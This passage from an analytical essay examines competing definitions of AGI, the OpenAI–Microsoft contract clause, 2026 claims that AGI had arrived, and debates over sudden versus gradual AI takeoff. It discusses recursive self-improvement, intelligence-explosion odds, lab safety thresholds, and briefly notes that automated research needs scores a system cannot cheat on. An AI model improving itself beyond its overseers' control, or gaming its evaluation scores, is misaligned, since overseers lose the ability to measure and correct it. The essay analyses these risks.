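On 3 September 2026 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, ended a press briefing about the model GPT-6 Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, broadly means AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Karpathy had claimed only that AI worked for programming. A claim of AGI covers most of what people do with their minds, which leaves far more room to disagree about the standard. Until April 2026 the label also affected who could sell OpenAI's technology and who received part of its revenue.

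### Rival standards

OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a standard of economic output, but "most" could refer to jobs, hours or wages, and the charter does not specify whether physical work counts. Someone who counts only well-paid desk work would announce AGI years before someone who includes nursing and bricklaying.

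A related standard is whether AI could replace a worker. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test" in which machines would have to do the jobs that people are paid to do. People in the AI industry often use an easier version, in which AI only has to replace a remote worker, who does the whole job through a computer. The Remote Labor Index comes close to testing this, and Claude Fable 5 still fell short on most of the index's projects.

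*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a psychological standard instead. It defines AGI as AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult, excluding physical skills. The paper calls this human-level AI, as opposed to "economy-level" AI, and does not offer it as a way to predict automation. AI could meet either standard without meeting the other. A well-educated adult cannot outperform specialists at most jobs, while a collection of narrow programs might do most paid work without any of them having an adult's range.

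An older use of the term separates how general a system is from how good it is. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Judged by generality alone, AGI is several years old. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig declared in a 2023 essay that AGI had arrived, because language models could already do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

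These are disagreements about which standard to apply, so they closely fit the idea of interpretive flexibility. Two people can agree on everything Astra does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

### What the label was worth to OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power. For years, the arrangement was that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the arrangement from 2019 until its end.

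| Date | What would establish AGI | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | No public test beyond the charter's definition | Microsoft's licence, which covered "pre-AGI" technology |
| 2023 | Reportedly, systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit | Microsoft's commercial rights |
| October 2025 | A declaration by OpenAI, verified by an expert panel | Exclusivity, revenue payments and access to research |
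| April 2026 | Nothing | Nothing |

The news site The Information reported the profit threshold in December 2024, from documents that OpenAI had given to investors. The $100 billion was roughly the maximum total profit that OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to receive. The threshold makes more sense as a contract term than as a definition of intelligence, since it protected the investors' rights until OpenAI could pay them in full. But profit depends on competitors as well as on the technology. Three companies with equally capable systems might undercut one another's prices so far that none of them earns $100 billion, while a company with a mediocre system and no rivals might earn that much.

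The agreement of October 2025 required an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI, so OpenAI no longer had sole control over the decision (OpenAI, 2025). Until AGI, Microsoft kept its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property and remained the only cloud company that could offer other developers access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would have access to confidential research methods until that verification or 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would last until 2032 whether or not AGI was reached.

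A declaration would therefore have cost Microsoft less than before, but a lot of money still depended on it. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts the revenue share at 20 percent, so a verified declaration would have saved OpenAI $2 billion on every $10 billion of revenue. As *OpenAI has an AGI problem* points out, OpenAI had an obvious reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had an obvious reason to make that difficult. Their interests partly overlapped, because Microsoft also owned about 27 percent of OpenAI, a stake that Fortune (2025) valued at around $135 billion, so it would have benefited indirectly from some of what OpenAI saved.

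Neither company published the definition that the panel would apply. OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement on 27 February 2026 that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). If the reported profit threshold was still part of that definition, the panel would have had to judge both a machine and a financial forecast.

Two months later the companies dropped the arrangement. The new terms, which Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April, made its licence non-exclusive until 2032. OpenAI would keep paying the same share of revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison and The Decoder both concluded that the clause was gone. Brockman confirmed this in September. According to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), he said that AGI was no longer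 tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

OpenAI made no public declaration of AGI during the six months in which a panel would have had to verify it. Its president welcomed the AGI era about four months after that requirement ended. He may have spoken because a declaration no longer needed verification, or because of Astra, which was OpenAI's largest training run and a much stronger model than those of the previous winter. The timing of a single declaration cannot show which mattered more.

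### Who said that AGI had arrived

Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and suggested that people might look back on Astra as the model that marked its arrival. In *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, Franzen (2026) connected the announcement with the charter's definition. But OpenAI did not show that Astra outperformed people at most economically valuable work, as Bauschard (2026) objected the next day in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*. Bauschard, who writes about education, settled on the term "proto-AGI".

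OpenAI's executives disagreed about how close the company was to AGI. Three days after the launch, *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI*, an article on the Chinese technology site TMTPost, reported an OpenAI executive's estimate that the company was 80 percent of the way to AGI and would have an internal AGI system by the end of 2026. A figure of 80 percent implies a scale for measuring progress, but the estimate is hard to reconcile with Brockman's view unless the two men were using different scales.

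In early September, after Astra's release, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said more bluntly that AGI had arrived, as Revell (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* describes this as his second such declaration that year. The first had relied on the popularity of AI agents. In August, according to *Jensen Huang szerint már itt van az AGI* on the Hungarian site PCWPlus, he considered the debate about AGI pointless and cared whether AI did useful work and made money. AGI has arrived by that standard, but the standard doesn't distinguish it from older software such as spreadsheets. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors, so Huang also had a commercial interest in the answer.

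Those who denied it mostly asked for something Astra had not been built to show. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who used the term AGI before companies adopted it, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn better than people from far less reading. That standard concerns how a machine acquires its abilities, so no amount of good work could meet it. Ben Goertzel, another early AGI researcher, had been using Astra and found that it only did things he could do himself, but faster. He felt it lacked a creative spark. Under the charter's standard, though, doing his work faster than he could would count in Astra's favour.

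Economists suggested looking at the bond market. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports their argument that explosive growth from AI should show up in real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. In the simplest textbook model, the real rate is

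r = ρ + γg,

where ρ measures impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If γ is 1, a rise in expected growth from 2 to 10 percent a year adds 8 percentage points to the real rate. The market did not react to Huang in anything like this way. That is good evidence that investors do not expect an explosion of growth, but it says less about Astra, since a machine could match a well-educated adult and still take decades to change the economy.

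The Decoder reports that Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, objected in February 2025 to companies awarding themselves AGI milestones, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called AGI "not a super useful term" that August. Two months later, their companies signed the agreement in which exclusivity and revenue depended on AGI. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also promised a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, but the forecast can hardly fail because they said they would "define what that means" when the time came.

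### A score out of a hundred

Hendrycks and his 32 co-authors tried to remove this vagueness by defining AGI with a score. They started from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists developed from a century of intelligence testing. They took ten areas of ability from the theory and adapted human tests for each. Each area is worth 10 percent of the score, and a system that reaches 100 percent counts as AGI.

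| Area (maximum 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

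The breakdown is more useful than the total. GPT-5 scored much higher than GPT-4 but got zero for storing long-term memories, the capability that many supporters of the missing-piece claim say is missing. Even full marks for memory would have raised GPT-5's total only from 57 to 67 percent, because it also lost marks in seven other areas.

That result depends on the decision to add the ten scores together. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objected that addition lets a strength in mathematics make up for having no memory at all. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root:

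G = (s₁ × s₂ × … × s₁₀)<sup>1/10</sup>.

A single zero makes G zero, so Fourati replaced zeros with a tiny positive number and got 16 percent for GPT-5 (he puts its total at 58 rather than 57). His preferred measure averages the results of a range of such rules, from lenient to strict, and gives 24 percent for GPT-5 and 7 percent for GPT-4.

Fourati reasonably argues that a serious weakness can hold back everything else, but his 16 percent figure depends largely on the tiny number he substitutes for GPT-5's zero. Substituting 1 percent would give about 39 percent. He adds that 24 percent is closer than 58 percent to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which two versions scored roughly 18 and 10 percent, but the scales are unrelated, so the closeness could be a coincidence.

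Whether adding memory looks like a large advance also depends on which average is used. Fourati considers a model identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30 percent for storing memories. Its ordinary total is 3 points higher than GPT-5's, while its geometric mean is about 55 rather than 16. Neither formula can show whether memory would make a system far more capable. Finding that out requires giving a system memory and testing whether its other abilities improve.

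The score has not become a regular measure of progress. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so when Brockman and Huang made their announcements, no recent model had a published score to compare with their claims.

### Whether a panel or a score can end the dispute

A panel can settle a question under a contract because the parties have agreed in advance to accept its answer. For OpenAI and Microsoft, a verdict that AGI had been achieved would have made it true under the contract, even if the experts had overlooked something. This is a small case of the strong reading of SCOT, and it resembles the cycling union's power to define a bicycle. But the panel's vote would not have bound Goertzel and Bach, who were not parties to the contract.

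Closure requires the groups involved to stop arguing, and OpenAI and Microsoft did not reach it even between themselves. They replaced the disputed term "AGI" with the years 2030 and 2032 and a limit on payments, which both companies can check without experts. The October agreement already contained one provision of this kind. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to limits on computing power, which is much easier to measure than intelligence.

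A score also fails to settle the question for people who prefer a different one. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, was one of Hendrycks's co-authors on the definition. When Huang declared AGI less than a year later, Marcus responded with a different test, a list of ten tasks he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. If even a co-author uses another standard, the group behind the definition has not yet settled on it. Marcus may simply have thought the tasks were easier to explain to the public, but that is also a reason one score is unlikely to suit everyone.

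*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published by the AGI Society, an organisation of AGI researchers, found that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, test or threshold. It compared Astra with a long list of proposed tests and concluded that none is generally accepted. It also noted that it was unclear which system was supposed to have earned the label. Within days of the announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model had generated the proposed proof, and Astra had then formalised and checked it. The work is therefore evidence about OpenAI's research as a whole, but only the formalisation and checking are evidence about Astra.

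The most striking result in the comparison comes from ARC-AGI-3, in which a system has to work out the goal and rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions. *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* (Harvey, 2026) reported that leading models scored under 1 percent and people 100 percent when the test appeared in March 2026. In September Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard software and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. ARC Prize, which runs the test, warns that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The warning fits its stated aim of measuring progress towards systems that learn new skills efficiently, though sceptics could call it moving the goalposts. A system can get a perfect score on one test and still fail elsewhere.

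### For and against a fixed definition

The case for fixing a definition is strongest for forecasts. Someone who predicts AGI by 2030 without saying what would count can claim to have been right whatever happens. Marcus and Brundage avoided this by naming ten tasks in advance and betting on whether AI would manage at least eight by the end of 2027. People who think the tasks are wrong can still see who wins. Similarly, a critic can dispute the weights in Hendrycks's score and still agree that GPT-5 got 57.

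Legal duties need fixed terms even more. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to the intelligence of future systems, with safeguards in place before each step up. Nobody can enforce such a limit unless the steps are defined beforehand, and a "spiritual concept" is too vague to define them. A company that may decide for itself, after training a model, whether it has taken the next step will be under pressure to decide that it has not.

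*AGI is not a milestone* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues against treating AGI as a threshold because no level of capability will produce sudden effects across the economy. Businesses take years to adopt a technology and reorganise their work around it, so a company that declares AGI gives businesses and governments no particular reason to act. The essay contrasts AGI with the first nuclear weapons, which unmistakably worked and had immediate consequences. Declaring AGI would also have had immediate consequences for OpenAI and Microsoft, but only because the two companies had written them into a contract.

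Their argument is persuasive about the economy but less so about safety. A model that can break into computers is dangerous as soon as someone can use it, however slowly offices adopt it. But this is a reason to define the dangerous ability rather than AGI. One model could be dangerous at 57 percent on Hendrycks's scale and another could be harmless at 95 percent if it lacked that ability. Fixed tests also become outdated quickly, as ARC-AGI-3 did in six months, and companies that know which test counts have a reason to train for it.

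OpenAI already uses a narrower threshold of this kind. Its safety framework has a "critical" level for cybersecurity, which a model reaches if it can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Fried reports that Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level. The company delayed the release for more safety tests and restricted the strongest cybersecurity abilities to a small group of trusted testers. The AGI announcement the same week created no obligations for anyone. However, OpenAI both wrote the definition of the cybersecurity threshold and judged whether its own model had met it, a weakness Microsoft had guarded against in October 2025.

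## What a sudden verdict shows about a sudden gain in capability

Many people who deny that AGI has arrived think that AI systems still lack one ability. Some of them expect performance to jump when developers supply it. Most people would recognise such a jump by a sudden change in their own verdict on whether AGI has arrived, but steady progress can also change that verdict suddenly.

### The argument and its advocates

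In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that language models are missing continual learning, the ability to keep improving from experience after training. He had spent probably more than a hundred hours trying to get them to help with his podcast, for example by tidying transcripts and picking out clips, and rated them five out of ten. A human editor who started at that level would improve with feedback, but a model loses whatever it picked up in one session by the next. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes on the mistake.

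The argument has four premises:

1. AI systems lack a capability that people have, such as learning on the job.
2. This lack is the main thing that keeps them from doing most work.
3. Developers will add the capability in one step, or nearly so.
4. Everything else that the work requires is already in place.

The conclusion is that performance will rise abruptly when developers add the capability.

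Patel accepted much of this. He expected "a huge discontinuity in the value of the models" once developers solved continual learning, partly because copies doing different jobs could pool what they learned. But he rejected the third premise. Companies release improvements early, so he expected a broken version first and plenty of warning. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as well as a person does. A jump in value could still follow these early versions if most of the value comes only when a model learns well enough to replace an employee. The jump would then depend partly on what employers demand.

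Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in a comment on the essay that the gap was one of degree. He thought AI systems were worse than people at judging their own work and needed more examples to learn from, but were improving at both. He also doubted the second premise, because in software engineering AI systems failed more often because they were confused than because they couldn't learn on the job. Another commenter, who had worked on the forecast *AI 2027*, expected developers to retrain models on recent work every week and eventually every day.

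Three researchers described a similar path in a September 2026 discussion, published as *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). Some of the details here come from a Chinese report on it, *我们距离RSI还有多远？* (张). Charlie O'Neill, of the model-training company Baseten, said that after hundreds of small updates a model begins to lose general abilities it had learned earlier. He also said that the coding tool Cursor tests its model every five hours and deploys the new version if it has improved. The three expected the interval between new models to shrink from three months to a week, a day and finally an hour, at which point continual learning would count as solved. If they are right, continual learning will arrive gradually rather than on a particular date, and people will decide how short the interval must be.

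Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more confident. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports his view that this kind of forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm he helped develop. He has a commercial interest in the claim because he co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously, though he will also have to demonstrate it. He thinks language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, so they may lack more than one thing.

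Patel has since changed his mind about the order of events. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he still argued that AGI was not imminent unless models soon learned on the job. By November 2026, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expected superintelligence by 2030 because AI would automate AI research. He had not concluded that models could now learn like people. In a follow-up, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he said that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, but "can't be my video editor". He now thought automated research could come first and supply the missing abilities.

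The same follow-up describes a study of pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Patel and a Princeton student compared datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering text and generating artificial text. This suggests that most of the progress came from many small improvements, although the next improvement could still be large.

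### Abrupt and gradual progress

The dispute over whether AI will advance abruptly is older than modern language models. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a 2008 debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, and the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to change the world gradually, as farming and industry had. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano defended gradual progress in his essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He predicted that the world economy would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Even this gradual path involves fast growth, since an economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19 percent a year.

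Christiano's main argument was that any extremely powerful AI system comes after a slightly worse one that would already transform the world. Developers try to make AI useful, so if a general ability is very valuable, they will build a weak version of it early, even if that version is somewhat expensive or slow.

Yudkowsky answered the essay point by point in September 2021, in an exchange with Christiano later published as a dialogue. He objected that a system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95 percent of the ability. Chimpanzees, for example, have most of the machinery of a human brain but far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. He imagined an AI with perception, concepts and memory, all of which chimpanzees have, and then added "some reflection" to make it human-like. In his scenario, 100 times the hardware would then let the AI start designing better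 versions of itself. This is a missing-piece argument, though he warned readers not to treat any one scenario as the basis of his view.

Christiano had already addressed the chimpanzee example in his essay. He argued that evolution was not selecting animals for their ability to build spaceships, so that ability could appear suddenly as a by-product, whereas AI developers aim directly at usefulness. Yudkowsky replied that this is a reason AI might develop differently but does not show that it will develop smoothly. He was right, but his own examples show only that nearly complete parts can give very incomplete results, not that AI is such a case.

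Several of Yudkowsky's examples measure acceptance rather than performance. He asked for an earlier company that had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has a tenth of Amazon's market value, or a cryptocurrency that had most of Bitcoin's ideas a year before it and handled a tenth of its transactions. But people prefer a shop or a currency that others already use, so a rival that is nearly as good can end up with almost no customers. AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is a better example because it performed far better than specialists expected. Even so, biologists had set the standard Yudkowsky used when he said that it was good enough to start replacing other methods and its predecessor was not.

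Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about Codex, then an OpenAI model for writing code and not the later agent of the same name. Yudkowsky said that it had "suddenly popped into existence" at a surprisingly high level. Christiano agreed that it was a radically better demonstration than anything before it, but said it still wasn't useful. Yudkowsky, who had not tried it, answered that some people online seemed to find it useful. They hardly disputed what the model could do, but Yudkowsky was comparing it with earlier programs, while Christiano was comparing it with what a programmer needs.

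Christiano expected "crappy coding assistants" followed by slightly less crappy ones, which fits the steady rise that METR later measured. But gradual progress can be very fast. In a post about Tom Davidson's model, Astral Codex Ten compared such progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. In the model, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Christiano himself, in a 2026 interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*), gave perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down.

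### Seven cases side by side

The bicycles, the missile and the AI systems differed in what people demanded of them and in who was able to end the argument.

| Case | Standard | Performance | Who judged | What ended the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety bicycle | Speed for some riders, safety for others | About as fast as its rivals and much less likely to throw the rider | Buyers, then makers | Sales, in about three years |
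| Air tyre | Speed, comfort and ease of repair | Fast and soft, but hard to mend at first | Racers, tourists and makers | Race victories, then tyres that riders could remove |
| Recumbent | A fair contest between riders | 1.8 percent beyond the old hour record | Delegates of the UCI | A vote, which settled it only for racing |
| Patriot missile | Warheads destroyed, or allies reassured | Probably very few warheads destroyed | The US Army, the maker and outside physicists | Nothing, though the Army kept its figure of 59 percent |
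| Perceptron | Recognising patterns, or computing any function | Proven limits with one trainable layer | AI researchers and funders | Theorems, failed training methods and lost funding, until better methods reopened it |
| Coding agents | Time saved, or work of an employee's standard | A fast and fairly steady rise | Programmers and testers | Nothing yet |
| AGI | Economic output, human range or profit | Strong but uneven | Companies and researchers | OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the term from their contract, while others still argue |

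No single added part changed every group's mind at once in any of these cases. The revival of neural networks through back-propagation came closest, but approval still spread over several years.

This is weaker evidence against the missing-piece claim than it may seem, because all seven cases are disputes. People would have little to dispute about a machine that plainly failed one day and plainly worked the next, so such jumps would be rare among these cases even if they were common in the history of technology.

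How quickly people reached a verdict was also a poor guide to how much the technology had improved. The handicapper at Liverpool came round to the air tyre within a day, though the tyre itself had not changed. Albert Pope resisted the safety bicycle until his customers wanted it.

### A model of sudden verdicts

METR's curve can show how steady progress would look to people with different standards. Written as a probability instead of odds, it gives the chance of success on a task of length t as

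p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)<sup>k</sup>),

where H is the 50% horizon. Suppose that k is 0.86, close to the 0.8 implied by GPT-5's figures, and that H doubles every four months without any jumps. Three groups want AI to do a task that takes a person eight hours. Researchers trying out ideas are satisfied if it succeeds half the time. Programmers who check the results want 80 percent, and a company that plans to leave the agent unsupervised wants 99 percent.

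Solving the equation for H gives the horizon that each group needs:

H = t × (p/(1 − p))<sup>1/k</sup>.

| Success rate wanted | 50% horizon needed | Time after the first group is satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 8 hours | – |
| 80 percent | about 40 hours | about 9 months |
| 99 percent | about 1,670 hours | about 31 months |

The 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, so the programmers have to wait until the 50% horizon reaches a working week. The company has to wait until it reaches about ten months of full-time work. With a doubling time of D, the wait after the first group is

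(D/k) × log₂(p/(1 − p)).

This formula does not include the length of the task. For a one-hour task, every date would come a year earlier, but the gaps between the groups would be the same. If H doubled every seven months, as METR first estimated, the gaps would be about 16 and 54 months.

Each group could honestly report that agents had suddenly begun to work. In the month before the programmers change their verdict, the success rate rises only from about 77.5 to 80 percent. People who notice only whether a tool is good enough for them would experience this small rise as a switch from failure to success. The groups would make three such announcements over two and a half years without any jump in performance.

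A missing piece would change the pattern if its effect were large enough. Suppose H is just under eight hours when developers add something that multiplies it by ten. The researchers and the programmers would both be satisfied that day, because nearly 80 hours is more than either group needs. The company would still have to wait about 18 months. To satisfy all three groups at once, the new piece would have to multiply H by about 209, the same gain as 31 months of ordinary progress.

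A sudden verdict from one group is almost no evidence of a jump in capability, since steady progress would produce one too. Much better evidence would be groups with very different standards changing their verdicts within the same few weeks. That did not happen with coding agents. Users disagreed by more than a year about the turning point, and the agents still fell short of Epoch AI's standard in November 2026. This counts strongly against an enormous jump in December 2025, but a doubling that month could easily have gone unnoticed.

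Real progress is less even than assumed here, because developers release new AI models at intervals. Everyone whose standard falls between the old model and the new one can change their verdict on the same day. With a release every three months, each would multiply H by about 1.7. A step of that size would let groups with similar standards change their verdicts together, but not the three groups in the example. The curve is also least reliable at 99 percent, where METR does not publish measurements.

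Success on a single task can jump as well. According to 张, O'Neill said that a model in training may go from passing a task 0.5 percent of the time to 90 percent, while the average over dozens of tasks rises smoothly. Someone who needs only that task could correctly report a sudden gain while METR correctly reported a steady trend.

### Other reasons for verdicts to coincide

Verdicts can also coincide because people hear the same news. Many people try a new tool once and do not return to it for months. If a well-known programmer's post persuades thousands of them to try again in the same week, they will all compare the new version with one they remember from months earlier. Under the model's assumptions, success on an eight-hour task would rise from 50 to about 74 percent in seven months. They would all see a large improvement at the same time, even though progress had been steady. An employer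 that buys a tool for all its staff could have the same effect.

*Where I stand on RSI* (Lambert, 2026) reports that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had rapidly revised their expectations about the pace of progress and its risks in the weeks before it was written. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI.) Lambert thinks that the labs and San Francisco's competitive AI scene amplify any concern about AI. He was writing about fear, but the same people could spread a favourable verdict on a coding tool just as fast. He also accepts that thousands of agents now do fairly productive work inside the labs, so more than the mood had changed.

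A blind test could separate the effect of publicity from that of performance. Testers could give programmers the models from before and after a supposed turning point without saying which was which. If the programmers now approved of the old model too, they had probably changed their minds because of the publicity or because their own standards had shifted. If they approved only of the new one, its performance would be the better explanation.

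People's opinion of a model can also fall while the model stays the same. 张 reports that in the September discussion, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman described a cycle in which each new model amazes people at first and then seems slow-witted as they use it. They may be finding faults that were always there or have begun to ask more of the model.

### Thresholds that nobody chooses

Some thresholds are physical. Yudkowsky's example is the nuclear pile, an early kind of reactor. When an atom in the pile splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. If each splitting causes m more on average, one splitting leads to m<sup>n</sup> splittings in the nth generation. A difference of 0.2 percent in m can determine whether the reaction grows or dies out. Over 10,000 generations, the number of splittings per generation grows about 22,000-fold if m is 1.001 and shrinks to about 1/22,000 of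 its initial value if m is 0.999.

No group sets this threshold, and persuasion cannot make a pile sustain a chain reaction when m is below 1. But people do choose what they want a pile for. The pile Enrico Fermi's team started in a Chicago squash court in 1942 produced about half a watt on its first run. It worked as a demonstration of a chain reaction, but anyone who wanted electricity would have called it a failure.

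People can also predict a physical threshold if they measure the right quantity. If an outside source adds s neutrons in each generation, and each neutron leads to an average of m neutrons in the next, the number in a pile below the threshold settles at s/(1 − m). This is 10 times s when m is 0.9, 100 times at 0.99 and 1,000 times at 0.999. The reciprocal of that number falls in a straight line as m rises and reaches zero when m is 1, so physicists can use it to predict when the reaction will sustain itself. It is less clear what to measure in AI. When Christiano proposed comparing the rate of progress from year to year, Yudkowsky asked, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?"

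### AI that speeds up AI research

AI research could have a threshold of this kind, because better AI can help researchers build still better AI. But a threshold does not guarantee an abrupt change. At m = 1.001, a quantity needs 693 generations to double. In a pile, that many generations take very little time, but if a generation of AI took six months to develop, they would take almost 350 years. For the change to be abrupt, each round of improvement has to either take very little time or produce a very large gain.

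In 2021 Christiano described rounds that become shorter. Once AI had made the whole field twice as fast, he said, it might double the speed again in another six months, then in three. If every doubling takes half as long as the one before, all of them together take

6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months.

If the first step takes six months and each later step takes 90 percent as long as the one before, an infinite series of steps takes only 60 months. In practice something would interrupt the series, such as a shortage of computing power. Even so, progress that begins at an ordinary rate could become extremely fast without anyone adding a missing piece.

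There is evidence that this acceleration has begun. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic's research, which included interviews with about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks roughly twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the baseline period as March 2024 to October 2025 and reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

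The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The Patriot dispute had a similar problem, because the Army's scores for individual Scuds were classified.

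The true rate of improvement has effects before anyone agrees on it. If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, they will reach a dangerous or useful ability sooner, even if sociologists and engineers still dispute the word "acceleration". The sociological argument can explain why people disagree about the speed, but their disagreement does not slow the research, which seriously limits the argument's scope.

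Anthropic had defined a threshold in advance, and people still disagreed about whether it had been reached. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that, under the company's safety policy, overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly be due to AI rather than to more computing power or other inputs. In its filing to go public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this investigation, read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. The verdict doesn't change how fast research is going, but any precautions that the policy attaches to the threshold depend on Anthropic's own verdict.

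Researchers' acceptance of AI can also affect the pace of progress, because AI speeds up research only if they use it. In their exchange, Christiano thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI for research, for reasons unrelated to its ability, and then one day became willing. Their change of verdict would then cause the sudden gain, but only if the systems were already capable of speeding up research. The developers in METR's first trial had accepted their AI tools and still worked more slowly with them.

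Automated research also needs its own standards. Cindy Wu objected on the social network X that to improve a score, someone first has to define one that a system cannot cheat on, and that this is most of the work of building AGI. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as how accurately a model predicts text it has not seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. The first measure has guided a great deal of progress. But a model can predict text extremely well and still fail as Patel's video editor, so Wu's objection still applies to some extent wherever people cannot easily specify what they want.

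Specialists who have thought about this for years still disagree. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will make AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo gives over 50 percent. They agree that the difference is not huge and that even a 20 percent chance warrants a serious plan.

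### When people agree on the standard first

Verdicts can be quick and uniform when people have agreed on the standard beforehand. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, and it was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

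The Lean community had already agreed to trust the checker, so its members did not have to negotiate what would count as a proof. After that, the result depended on logic, as it did with the perceptron's four inequalities. A sociologist can still study how mathematicians came to trust computer proofs. People also have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis, because the checker can verify a formal statement but not whether it matches what mathematicians meant by the original.

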